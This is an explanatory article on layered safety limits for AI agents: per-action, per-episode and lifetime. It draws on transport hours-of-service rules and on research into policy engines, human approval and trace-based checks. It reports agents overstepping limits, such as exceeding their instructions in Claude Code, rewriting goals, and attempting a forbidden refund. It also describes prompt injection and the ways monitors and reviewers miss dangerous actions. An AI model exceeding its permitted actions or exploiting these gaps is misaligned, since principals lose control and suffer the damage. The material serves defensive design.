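# Safety constraints on AI agents over short and long horizons

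## Background: agents, time scales and hours-of-service rules

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that acts through tools such as payments, email or code with little supervision between steps. Safety constraints limit what an agent may do in a single step, in a whole task, or over the months or years it runs. Limits on single steps are not enough to keep an agent safe over longer periods, because a thousand steps that each look harmless can add up to a result that nobody would have approved.

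Transport regulators have dealt with a similar problem for most of a century. One more hour of driving is rarely dangerous in itself, and much of the risk comes from the hours before it. The Interstate Commerce Commission issued the first US limits for commercial drivers in 1938, according to the National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016), an expert review requested by the US truck regulator. Such limits, called hours-of-service rules, legally cap driving or duty time and require minimum rest over a shift, a week or a longer period. Regulators have amended these rules repeatedly and researchers have studied them for decades, but limits on AI agents have no comparable record yet.

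### Three caps on a purchasing agent

A small architecture firm lets an agent buy its office supplies. The firm is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and to whom the agent's risk is attributed. Each order is an action, meaning a single tool call or other step that has an effect outside the model. An office manager gives the agent a shopping list, and the agent works through it and stops. That run from start to stop is an episode, which in this example is a session. The deployment lifetime is the whole time the firm keeps the agent in service, across all episodes, restarts and copies.

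The firm caps spending at $200 per order, $500 per session and $2,000 per calendar month. Checking the per-order cap requires only the price of the order, with no memory of earlier ones. The other two caps are budgets, which limit a quantity that accumulates, so software has to keep a running total for each and restart it at the right time. A budget's window is the period over which the total accumulates, and a reset is the event that returns the total to its starting value. The session total resets when a new session begins, and the monthly total resets on the first of the month.

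Write x for the price of the next order, S for the amount the agent has already spent in the session, and M for the amount it has spent in the month. The order may go ahead only if

x ≤ 200, and S + x ≤ 500, and M + x ≤ 2,000.

So the largest order the agent may place at any moment is the smallest of three numbers: 200, 500 − S and 2,000 − M. Whichever cap supplies that smallest number is the binding limit, the one that shapes behaviour. A month might go like this:

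| Day | Orders placed | Session total | Month so far | Order refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | $180, $150, $120 | $450 | $450 | $90 (session would reach $540) |
| 9th | $195, $190, $95 | $480 | $930 | none |
| 15th | $160, $160, $150 | $470 | $1,400 | none |
| 22nd | $199, $140, $111 | $450 | $1,850 | none |
| 28th | $130 | $130 | $1,980 | $60 (month would reach $2,040) |

The $90 order on the 3rd is the cheapest of that day and less than half the per-order cap, but it fails because of the three orders before it. The $60 order on the 28th is well under both the per-order cap and the session cap, but it fails because of what the agent bought over the previous three and a half weeks. A reviewer who saw either order alone would have no reason to stop it.

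Without the monthly budget, the agent could spend $500 every time a person or a scheduling program started a session. Without either budget, it could place a hundred orders at $199, which would cost the firm $19,900 even though each order complied with the per-order cap. That cap limits the size of a single mistake but not total spending.

None of the three caps covers the deployment lifetime either. At $1,980 a month, the agent spends $71,280 in three years without breaking a rule. That is probably fine for office supplies, because the firm needs paper every month and expects to pay for it. A monthly allowance would be strange for something irreversible, such as sending confidential records to outsiders, because it would allow more damage every month for as long as the agent stays in service.

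### The US truck rules

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates US trucks and buses. For drivers who carry goods, FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* lists four main limits:

- A driver may drive at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty.
- All of that driving must fall within 14 consecutive hours of coming on duty.
- After 8 cumulative hours of driving, the driver must stop driving for at least 30 consecutive minutes.
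- A driver may not drive after 60 hours on duty in 7 consecutive days, or 70 hours in 8, depending on which schedule applies.

Each limit counts something different. The 11-hour cap counts driving time. The 14-hour cap counts all time since the driver started work, including meal breaks. The break rule counts driving time since the last interruption of at least half an hour, which can be spent on other work, such as paperwork or unloading. (Before 2020, the break was required after 8 hours of duty; FMCSA changed that to 8 hours of driving.) The weekly cap counts all work, including driving. All four limits restrict only driving, so a driver who has reached them all may still load freight.

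The arithmetic is the same as for the purchasing agent. The number of hours a driver may drive before the next compulsory stop is the smallest of four remainders: 11 minus the hours driven this shift, 14 minus the hours since coming on duty, 8 minus the hours driven since the last break, and 60 or 70 minus the hours worked in the past 7 or 8 days, respectively.

This example covers two days for a driver on the 70-hour schedule who starts rested, with no hours counted toward the eight-day total. The first day follows a worked log in FMCSA's *Hours of Service Examples* (2022), and the second is an invented continuation that includes a slow warehouse.

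| Time | What the driver has just done | Driving (max 11) | Window (max 14) | Driving since break (max 8) | Eight-day total (max 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 11:00 | 1 h of work before setting off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16:00 | 5 h driving | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 17:00 | 1 h off duty | 5 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 23:00 | 6 h driving | 11 | 13 | 6 | 12 |
| 24:00 | 1 h other work | 11 | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| Day 2, 10:00 | 10 h in the sleeper berth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
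| 11:00 | 1 h of work before setting off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 15:00 | 4 h driving | 4 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| 19:00 | 4 h supervising unloading | 4 | 9 | 0 | 22 |
| 24:00 | 5 h driving | 9 | 14 | 5 | 27 |

On the first day, the driver reaches the 11-hour driving cap at 23:00. Without the hour off at 16:00 or a similar pause, the driver would have had to stop at 19:00 for the required break. On the second day, the driver drives for only nine hours before the window closes at midnight, leaving two driving hours unused because of the wait at the warehouse. Going off duty during the wait would have lowered the eight-day total by four hours, but the window would still have closed at midnight unless the wait was part of a split rest. A driver may split the ten-hour rest into two parts, with at least seven hours in the sleeper berth and at least two more there or elsewhere. If the parts add up to at least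 ten hours, neither counts against the 14 hours.

If the driver keeps alternating 13-hour and 14-hour days, the eight-day total reaches 67 after five days. That leaves three hours for the sixth. FMCSA works through a case with the same figure: a driver begins a Monday with 67 hours on the count, finishes three hours of work by 13:00, and at 15:00 gets behind the wheel for one more hour. That hour breaks the law, though the driver has driven at most four hours all day. At midnight the ten hours from the previous Monday drop out of the count and the driver has five hours to use again. This is a rolling window, which always looks back the same distance, whereas the purchasing agent's month is a fixed window that starts again on a set date. (Truck drivers can also clear the count by taking 34 consecutive hours off.)

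The effect of a limit depends on what it counts, as the US rules for bus drivers show. Bus drivers may drive up to 10 hours after 8 hours off and may not drive after 15 hours on duty, but the 15 hours exclude time off duty. In one of the agency's examples of a lawful schedule, a bus driver comes on duty at 08:00 and is still driving shortly before 06:00 the next morning, almost 22 hours later, because short off-duty periods do not count toward the limit. The 14-hour window for truck drivers would prohibit this schedule.

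These were the standing federal figures in early December 2026, with one temporary exception. In September the Trump administration responded to high fuel costs by raising the limit to 16 hours a day for 90 days, ending in mid-December, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Trump Administration Eases Truckers' Driving Hours Amid Fuel Crisis* (2026). Chemello's *Gas And Diesel Truckers Can Now Work 16 Hours A Day* (2026) describes the waiver as a measure for drivers who haul gas and diesel. More lasting changes may follow from two trials that the agency plans for 2027. One would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock, and the other would allow different splits of sleeper rest, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026). Garner-Bunch's *Rethinking the clock* (2026) reports that in October the agency published notices on the data it wants from participating drivers, and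 that it hopes to ease problems including waiting time at warehouses.

### European drivers and American pilots

Drivers in the European Union may drive 9 hours a day, or 10 on two days of the week, and no more than 56 hours in a week or 90 in two weeks, according to the European Labour Authority (2023). They must take a 45-minute break for every four and a half hours of driving, so they have to stop well before American drivers do. Daily rest is 11 hours. According to the European Union's *EU rules for working in road transport*, a driver may cut this to 9 hours up to three times between weekly rests, and must take 45 hours of continuous rest after six days of driving.

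For a driver on an ordinary six-day week, the weekly cap of 56 hours adds nothing to the daily one, since four days of nine hours and two of ten total exactly 56. The two-week cap does add a limit, because a driver who uses all 56 hours in one week has only 34 left for the next. The European weekly figures count only driving, so the 56-hour cap is not directly comparable to the American 60-hour cap.

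US airline crews work under Part 117 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which limits duty periods according to start time and number of flight legs. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, lists the limits for crews without relief pilots in *Table B to Part 117*. A pilot who starts between 07:00 and 11:59 may be on duty for 14 hours if flying one or two legs, but only 11.5 hours if flying seven or more. A pilot who starts between midnight and 03:59 may be on duty for 9 hours. Within the duty period, pilots may fly for at most 8 or 9 hours, depending on when they report, according to *14 CFR 117.25*, a copy of the rest rules published by the pilots' union ALPA. The same rules require ten hours of rest before duty, with an opportunity for eight uninterrupted hours of sleep, and 30 consecutive hours free of all duty in every 168.

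The eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* adds cumulative caps to these limits: 60 duty hours in any 168 consecutive hours, 190 duty hours in any 672, 100 flight hours in any 672, and 1,000 flight hours in any 365 consecutive days. Unlike the European weekly cap, the longer airline limits rule out schedules that the shorter ones would allow. Four weeks at 60 duty hours would total 240, but the rule allows only 190. A pilot who flew 100 hours in every four-week stretch would reach 1,000 after 280 days and then have to stop, so a pilot who wants to fly all year can average only about 77 hours per four weeks.

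| | US trucks | EU trucks | US airlines (no relief pilots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift | 11 h driving within 14 h | 9 h driving, 10 h twice a week | 8 or 9 h flying within 9 to 14 h of duty |
| Rest before it | 10 h | 11 h, with some 9 h rests | 10 h, including 8 h sleep opportunity |
| About a week | 60 h work in 7 days or 70 h in 8 | 56 h driving | 60 h duty |
| Two to four weeks | no cap | 90 h driving in two weeks | 190 h duty and 100 h flying in four weeks |
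| A year | no cap | no driving cap | 1,000 h flying |

Two details of the airline caps are relevant to agents. The caps apply to a pilot's total flying for all airlines, so working for a second airline does not allow a pilot to fly more hours. The airline may not schedule a flight that would exceed a cap, and the pilot may not accept one.

### What each layer is for

According to the National Academies, hours rules have two purposes: to limit time on task and to leave time for rest and sleep. The 11-hour driving cap and the half-hour break limit time on task. The 14-hour window prevents driving at the end of a very long day, the ten hours off give the driver a chance to sleep, and the weekly cap addresses tiredness that builds up over several days. The rules are based on the assumption that long hours cause fatigue, fatigue worsens driving, and worse driving causes crashes. Laboratory studies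 leave little doubt that tired people react more slowly and make bad decisions. The difficulty is in estimating a driver's fatigue from hours alone.

The National Academies reviewed the main studies of the driving cap, and the evidence is mixed. Jones and Stein (1989) compared trucks that had crashed in Washington State with trucks passing the same spot a week later. Using hours from drivers' own logbooks, they estimated that the crash risk after more than 8 hours of driving was 1.8 times the risk at 2 hours or less. Hanowski and colleagues (2008) put recording equipment in 46 trucks and followed 98 drivers over 2.3 million miles. They found that dangerous incidents did not rise with hours at the wheel and were most frequent in the first hour. Blanco and colleagues (2011) used similar methods on 97 drivers and found more incidents in the eleventh hour than in the first or second, but could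 not distinguish the rate in the eleventh hour from that in the tenth.

Jovanis and colleagues (2011) studied actual crashes, using the logs of 1,564 drivers. Among carriers that combine many customers' freight in one truck, the odds of a crash rose steadily from the fifth hour to the eleventh. For full-truckload carriers, the late-hours risk appeared only in combination with certain multi-day work patterns.

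Together, these studies make it likely that driving long hours raises risk for at least some kinds of work, but they provide very little evidence about where to set the limit. In its 2011 revision, the regulator, FMCSA, favoured a 10-hour limit but was "unable to definitively demonstrate" the case for one, and left the limit at 11 hours.

The evidence for the 14-hour window is weaker. Blanco and colleagues found that the incident rate kept rising into the fourteenth hour of a shift. But this was a single study of modest size, and most of its incidents were near-crashes and lane departures, which the National Academies treat as uncertain proxies for crashes. The evidence for breaks is stronger. Jovanis and colleagues found fewer crashes among drivers who took them, in both kinds of freight, and Blanco and colleagues found fewer incidents in the first hour after a pause from driving. Those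 pauses included other work, so the finding fits the current rule, which counts unloading as a break.

The law can require ten hours off duty but cannot make a driver sleep during them. Hours rules "cannot mandate rest", as the National Academies put it. McCartt and colleagues (2008) interviewed 1,921 long-distance drivers at weigh stations before and after the last big change to the daily limits, which raised the minimum rest from 8 hours to 10 and the driving cap from 10 to 11. Many drivers reported more sleep after the change, but the share who admitted to dozing at the wheel in the past month also rose. Both findings rely on self-reports, and because rest and driving time rose together, it is hard to separate their effects. A uniform number of hours also does not account for differences in people's health and need for sleep, as the CDC's *Driver Fatigue on the Job* points out.

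In support of the weekly cap, there is "some evidence" that fatigue builds up across days, from a field study of 80 drivers by Wylie and colleagues (1996), but the study monitored each driver for only four or five days. In the same study, time of day had the strongest influence on fatigue, and the number of hours driven was not a strong predictor of fatigue in daytime driving. The airline table takes account of when a shift starts, but the US truck limits allow eleven hours of driving whether it is done by day or overnight.

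Nobody knows how many crashes the hours-of-service rules together prevent, because the number caused by fatigue is also unknown. A federal database recorded a sleeping or fatigued truck driver in 1.5 percent of fatal large-truck crashes in 2013, but that figure is almost certainly too low, since police at the roadside can seldom tell whether a driver was fatigued. Investigators who looked closely at 182 crashes that killed the truck driver in 1987 and 1988 blamed fatigue for 31 percent of them. A later federal study found a fatigued truck driver in 13 percent of serious crashes but did not establish that fatigue was to blame. The National Academies concluded that the available data would not support a reliable estimate.

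So the layers have a sensible rationale, but their exact numbers are partly convention, and the firm's figure of $200 per order is also a convention.

### Where the comparison fails

Hours-of-service rules use driving hours as a proxy for fatigue, which is itself a proxy for crash risk. The purchasing agent's budgets are set in dollars, which are what the firm stands to lose. This makes the principal's job easier than the truck regulator's when the harm is financial. For harms without a price, such as a leaked client file, the principal also needs a proxy, which may not track the damage.

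A driver's shift limit can reset overnight because ten hours off let the driver recover. Ten idle hours neither change a language model nor restore the money it has spent. When the purchasing agent's monthly count returns to zero, the firm has decided to trust the agent with another $2,000. That may be a good decision, but it needs a justification other than rest.

Unlike drivers and pilots, agents can be copied. The airline rule can add up a pilot's hours across employers because the pilot is one person. If the firm runs ten copies of its agent and each keeps its own monthly count, the $2,000 cap becomes $20,000. Even a shared count can fail. If two copies both read that $1,850 has been spent and then place a $130 order at the same time, each order was within the limit when checked, but the month's total is now $2,110. A budget for agents therefore has to apply to the principal, across all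 copies, and the software has to reserve the money before it places an order.

Agents can also reach their limits much faster than drivers can. Even with no legal limit, a driver could drive only 24 hours in a day, and it takes an hour to exceed a limit by an hour. An agent has no such natural ceiling. The firm's caps would permit four $500 sessions back to back on the first morning of the month, and software could finish them before anyone had opened the first invoice. A long window limits the total but doesn't spread it out. A check at the end of the day catches a tired driver's pattern in time to change the next day's schedule, but it may catch an agent's pattern only after the whole budget has been spent.

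The law also relies on drivers and pilots in a way that a principal cannot rely on an agent. Pilots break the law themselves if they accept a flight over the limit, and they must say so if a planned rest will not give them eight hours for sleep. Truck drivers can notice that they are drowsy and pull over, and professionals may be better than most people at judging when to stop. Designers can program an agent to refuse or to raise an alarm, but it has no licence to lose, and legal responsibility stays with people and companies.

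Finally, no hours rule sets a lifetime limit. The longest cap in any of the three regimes looks back 365 days, and flights older than that no longer count. A pilot who flies 1,000 hours a year for thirty years logs 30,000 hours without breaking the annual rule. That is reasonable for fatigue, because a flight from last spring does not affect how tired the pilot is today, but a file that an agent leaked last spring is still exposed. A cap on that kind of harm would need a count that covers the agent's whole deployment, and the transport rules contain no model for one.

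## Limits on a single action

The architecture firm's $200 cap on each order is a limit on a single action. Software can enforce this cap because a language model cannot spend money on its own. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments such as an item, a supplier and a price. Other software carries out the request, and a check between the model and that software can stop an order over $200 before it reaches the supplier.

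### From proposed call to decision

The firm might write its rule for orders like this:

```
when an agent calls place_order:
    if the caller is not the purchasing agent:      deny
    if the price is above $200:                     deny
    if the supplier is not on the approved list:    ask the office manager
    otherwise:                                      allow
```

A check under this rule has four steps:

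1. The agent proposes a call to place_order for $180 of toner.
2. A policy engine, which is a program that runs outside the model, intercepts the call and reads the caller's identity, the name of the tool and the arguments.
3. The engine compares these with the rule.
4. The engine allows the call, denies it, or holds it until a person answers. After a denial, the agent may try something else.

An order for toner from an approved supplier goes through immediately, while one from an unknown supplier waits for the office manager's approval. An order for $240 fails regardless of the supplier.

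AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a policy engine for agents. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why the engine runs outside the model. A model can make mistakes, and an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that the model reads (prompt injection). Either can make the model exceed a spending cap that exists only in its instructions. AWS therefore advises developers to treat the model as untrusted.

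Some of the engine's inputs are more reliable than others. The caller's identity comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the price and the supplier. If the agent enters $180 for an item that costs $1,800, the order passes the check unless the ordering tool compares the figure with the supplier's own price. The engine also cannot determine whether the office needs toner.

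### Stateless policies

AWS customers write these rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives an example rule that lets a customer-service agent issue refunds below $500. A request to refund $450 passes if the login token contains the right username. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so a developer who wants a person to decide needs additional software.

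Cedar is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory of earlier requests. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only information a rule can normally use about a call is the caller, the tool, the gateway the call passes through and the call's input.

Simple rules are fast to evaluate and can be analysed mathematically before anyone relies on them. In one of AWS's examples, a rule blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an administrator adds a condition so that it applies only to orders over 200 units. The edit loosens the rule, though it looks like an extra restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount. Cedar's analysis tool reports that the new version is more permissive.

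Cedar gives the same answer to a request however many times the agent makes it. As a result, it can restrict a single action but cannot describe a sequence of actions (InfoQ, 2026).

### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language with a wider choice of responses. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is an imminent transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement step is to ask the user for confirmation. The agent therefore asks if Bob is a new colleague, but not if he is the user's son. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action such as slowing a car, or make the language model reconsider its plan. Conditions may draw on earlier steps in the run, but most of the published examples test the current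 step or situation.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent had not written the flaw that the instructions asked for. In the other 23 categories, they flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

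The rules stopped a household-robot agent from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, including breakages. Without the rules, the agent caused breakages in 79 percent of cases. With the rules, the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59 to 54 percent. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking a condition took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for an average run of the coding agent.

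These results are good for hazards that someone has foreseen, since the researchers wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a tenth of the coding cases caught 87 percent of the rest. Some of its rules protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. One robot rule banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a houseplant.

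Some harms are hard to express as a condition on a single step. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) applied three default AgentSpec rules, covering file deletion, data uploads and access to system files, to recorded agent runs. The harms in those runs included agents rewriting their goals or drifting from their roles, and the paper notes that the rules are a poor match for harms of this kind.

Rules also go out of date as developers change models and add tools. In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) revise AgentSpec rules automatically, using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. On 291 recorded runs, the method cut false alarms by up to 94 percent while still catching most unsafe runs. They suggest that users' approvals and refusals could supply the labels, though this would work only if users look at what they approve.

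### Approval by a person

Asking a person before each action is also a per-action limit, with the person in place of the policy engine. Until August 2026, this was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users could switch it off, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that they did so more often as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

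Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Watching works well for code, which a user can test and usually undo, but less well for an email that has already been sent. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of actions by agents using its models through its public interface were irreversible.

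Anthropic argued that requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has a commercial interest in less friction, but its later data do suggest that approval offers little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. The same users also reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, so they do not approve everything by habit.

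Anthropic also tested directly whether people block dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked it. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a language model judges each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so people protecting their own files may block more. That difference does not as easily explain the decline within a session, which resembles the time-on-task problem in trucking. A break might help a tired reviewer, but Anthropic reports no test of this.

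Researchers outside the company have found similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

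*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour instead of self-reports, following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. Approval rose from 28 percent in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42 percent in their latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure quality directly.

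Even an attentive reviewer may not have enough information. Prompts often show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

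Another option is for people to set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. This group blocked about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60 percent for people who decided on each action individually. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment does not show why the rules did worse, but it does not support the idea that writing rules protects users who mostly choose "ask".

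### The arithmetic of repetition

A small risk per action becomes a large one when an agent acts thousands of times. Suppose that each action has a probability p of causing a failure, and that failures are independent, so one action's outcome does not change the odds for the next. An action goes well with probability 1 − p, and N actions all go well with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

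1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an agent takes N = 1,000 independent actions, each with a probability p = 0.001 of failing, the chance that none fails is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent. The average number of failures per run is N × p = 1, but some runs have several and others none.

A principal can also start from an acceptable lifetime risk and solve for p:

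p = 1 − (1 − lifetime risk)^(1/N).

To keep the total risk at 1 percent over 10,000 actions, the risk of each action has to be about one in a million. An agent that takes 50 actions a day reaches 10,000 in under seven months.

Anthropic's test allows a rough comparison of checks. As an illustration, if one in every 1,000 actions an agent proposes is dangerous, and a failure occurs whenever the check misses one, then p is 0.001 times the share of dangerous actions that the check misses.

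| Check on each action | Dangerous actions caught | Failure within 1,000 actions | Failure within 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Human approval, as in Anthropic's test | 13.6% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Automated check, as in the same test | 89% | 10% | 67% |
| Hypothetical check | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

An automated check that catches 89 percent of dangerous actions greatly reduces the risk of failure in a short run, but over 10,000 actions a failure is still more likely than not. To reach the 1 percent target, either the check must miss only one dangerous action in a thousand or the agent must propose far fewer of them.

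### Correlated failures

Real failures often share a cause, such as a misread instruction, a malicious web page or a badly written rule. Suppose that one agent in 100 has a faulty setting that makes a tenth of its actions fail, while the other 99 never fail. The average p is still 0.001, but the chance that a randomly chosen agent fails at least once in 1,000 actions is now about 1 percent instead of 63 percent, and the faulty agent fails about 100 times. When failures cluster like this, the formula overstates the chance that an agent fails at all and understates the chance that it fails many times. The one-in-a-million target still works, because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed N × p, however the failures are related.

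Adding a second check also helps less when both checks tend to miss the same actions. If two checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, both miss only 1 percent when their errors are independent, but the second adds nothing when their errors are identical. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers blocked only 6 of those, so requiring approval from both would have left 110 misses. The testers blocked 15 percent of the commands the automated check caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed.

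The automated check's misses may also share a cause. In an earlier evaluation, it let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A second check that assesses consent in the same way would probably repeat the error.

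### Order, totals and other agents

Even if a per-action check always applied its rule correctly, it would miss harms that no single call causes, including some that depend on the order of calls. Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads login credentials and then contacts an outside service. Each step can be routine, but together they may leak the credentials. A stateless rule also cannot require that a person approved a share sale within the past hour. AWS has therefore added policies that use a session's history, which it describes in *Temporal policies*.

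A limit on each action also doesn't limit the total. Under the rule that permits refunds below $500, an agent can issue a hundred refunds of $499 and pay out $49,900, because Cedar's consistency guarantees that the last request gets the same decision as the first.

Dividing work among agents creates a similar gap. One of the architecture firm's agents might be allowed to read client files and save summaries in a shared folder, while another is allowed to email outsiders but not to open client files. If the second agent emails a summary that the first one saved, confidential information leaves the firm even though each call was permitted.

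## Limits within one episode

A check needs a record of the first 99 refunds of $499 to catch the hundredth. That record is usually a trace, an ordered list of the calls an agent has made during an episode and their results. A trace makes two kinds of limit possible. One restricts the order of calls, for example by requiring an agent to confirm a customer's identity before reading their orders. The other is a budget that caps a total, such as the architecture firm's limit of $500 per session.

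### Rules about order

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each proposed call against the trace. In one example from tau-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks, a customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. The researchers first tried DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge compliance, but the agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details.

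In Agent-C, a developer writes the policy as a logical formula. In simplified form:

if the agent reads order o at step t, then at some earlier step t′ < t it identified a customer, and that customer owns o.

The check has four steps:

1. The model proposes a call that would read Li's order.
2. Agent-C provisionally adds the call to the end of the trace.
3. It translates the longer trace and the policy into one formula and passes this to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for any way the episode could continue without breaking the policy.
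4. If such a continuation exists, the tool runs and its output joins the trace. If none exists, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

The call fails at first because Li's trace is empty and no later action can put an identity check before this call. Once the agent has identified Li, the same call passes. A call to read someone else's order still fails because the owner does not match.

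Agent-C needs to search for a continuation when a policy requires a later step, such as "after opening a file, close it". An agent that has just opened a file can still close it, so Agent-C allows the call. Agent-C can refuse a forbidden step but cannot make the model take a required one, such as closing the file. It checks again when the agent tries to finish, and if the file is still open, the episode ends in an error state.

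Kamath and colleagues prove that a trace that complies with the formula still complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. The proof assumes that no other process changes the shop's records in the meantime. It also covers only the formula, which may not capture everything the shop wants.

The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from tau-bench, with another language model playing the customer. They compared it with unguarded agents and, for the open Qwen3 models only, with AgentSpec. "Completed" in this table means the agent finished the task without breaking the policy.

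| Model | Guard | Retail: complied | Retail: completed | Airline: complied | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93% | 77% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | none | 92% | 71% | 71% | 38% |
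| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 43% |

The perfect compliance scores are to be expected, since the researchers measured compliance with the same policies they had encoded. The completion figures are more informative. Although Agent-C blocks calls, agents using it completed more tasks within policy than unguarded agents did, probably because a refused call gives the model another chance to do the task properly. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks with the largest Qwen3 model, and worse in the other five comparisons.

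In a further 17 retail scenarios, the simulated customer asked for something the policy forbids. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in five of the 17 (29 percent). In one retail task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and the model tried to issue it against its instructions. The trace alone may not show how the customer paid, so Agent-C looks up the payment method in the shop's records. No forbidden request succeeded under Agent-C. AgentSpec also stopped all of them in four of its six combinations of model and domain, so its main weakness in these tests was ordinary compliance.

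The extra safety slows the agent down. An average task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds under Agent-C, 409 under AgentSpec and 333 unguarded. Writing the formulas may be easier than it looks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy from plain English into formulas, the smallest Qwen3 model scored the same as it did with the researchers' version.

### Dogwood's session history

*Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes a commercial check of this kind, which AWS introduced in August 2026. Developers write "temporal policies" in Dogwood, a new open-source language that also accepts any Cedar policy. The policy engine records an event when it authorises a request and another when the tool returns a result. A rule can require that a certain event happened within a set period, or that nothing has cancelled it since. Rules can also count events or add up amounts.

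AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses a banking agent as its example. One rule permits a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up within the past hour in the same session. If the model invents an account number, or looks up one account and enters another, the engine denies the transfer. Another rule limits each approval to one transfer by requiring that no transfer has completed since the approval arrived. As written, this rule could apparently let through two transfers sent at nearly the same moment on one approval, because neither would have completed when the engine checked the other.

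The budget rule forbids a transfer if the session's requested total over the past five minutes, including the transfer under review, reaches 3,000. If each transfer is for 1,000, the rule permits the first two and blocks the third. To let an agent spend exactly 3,000, the rule would have to forbid only totals above 3,000. Because the rule adds up requests instead of completed transfers, a transfer that the engine permits but the bank then rejects still counts toward the total until it leaves the five-minute window.

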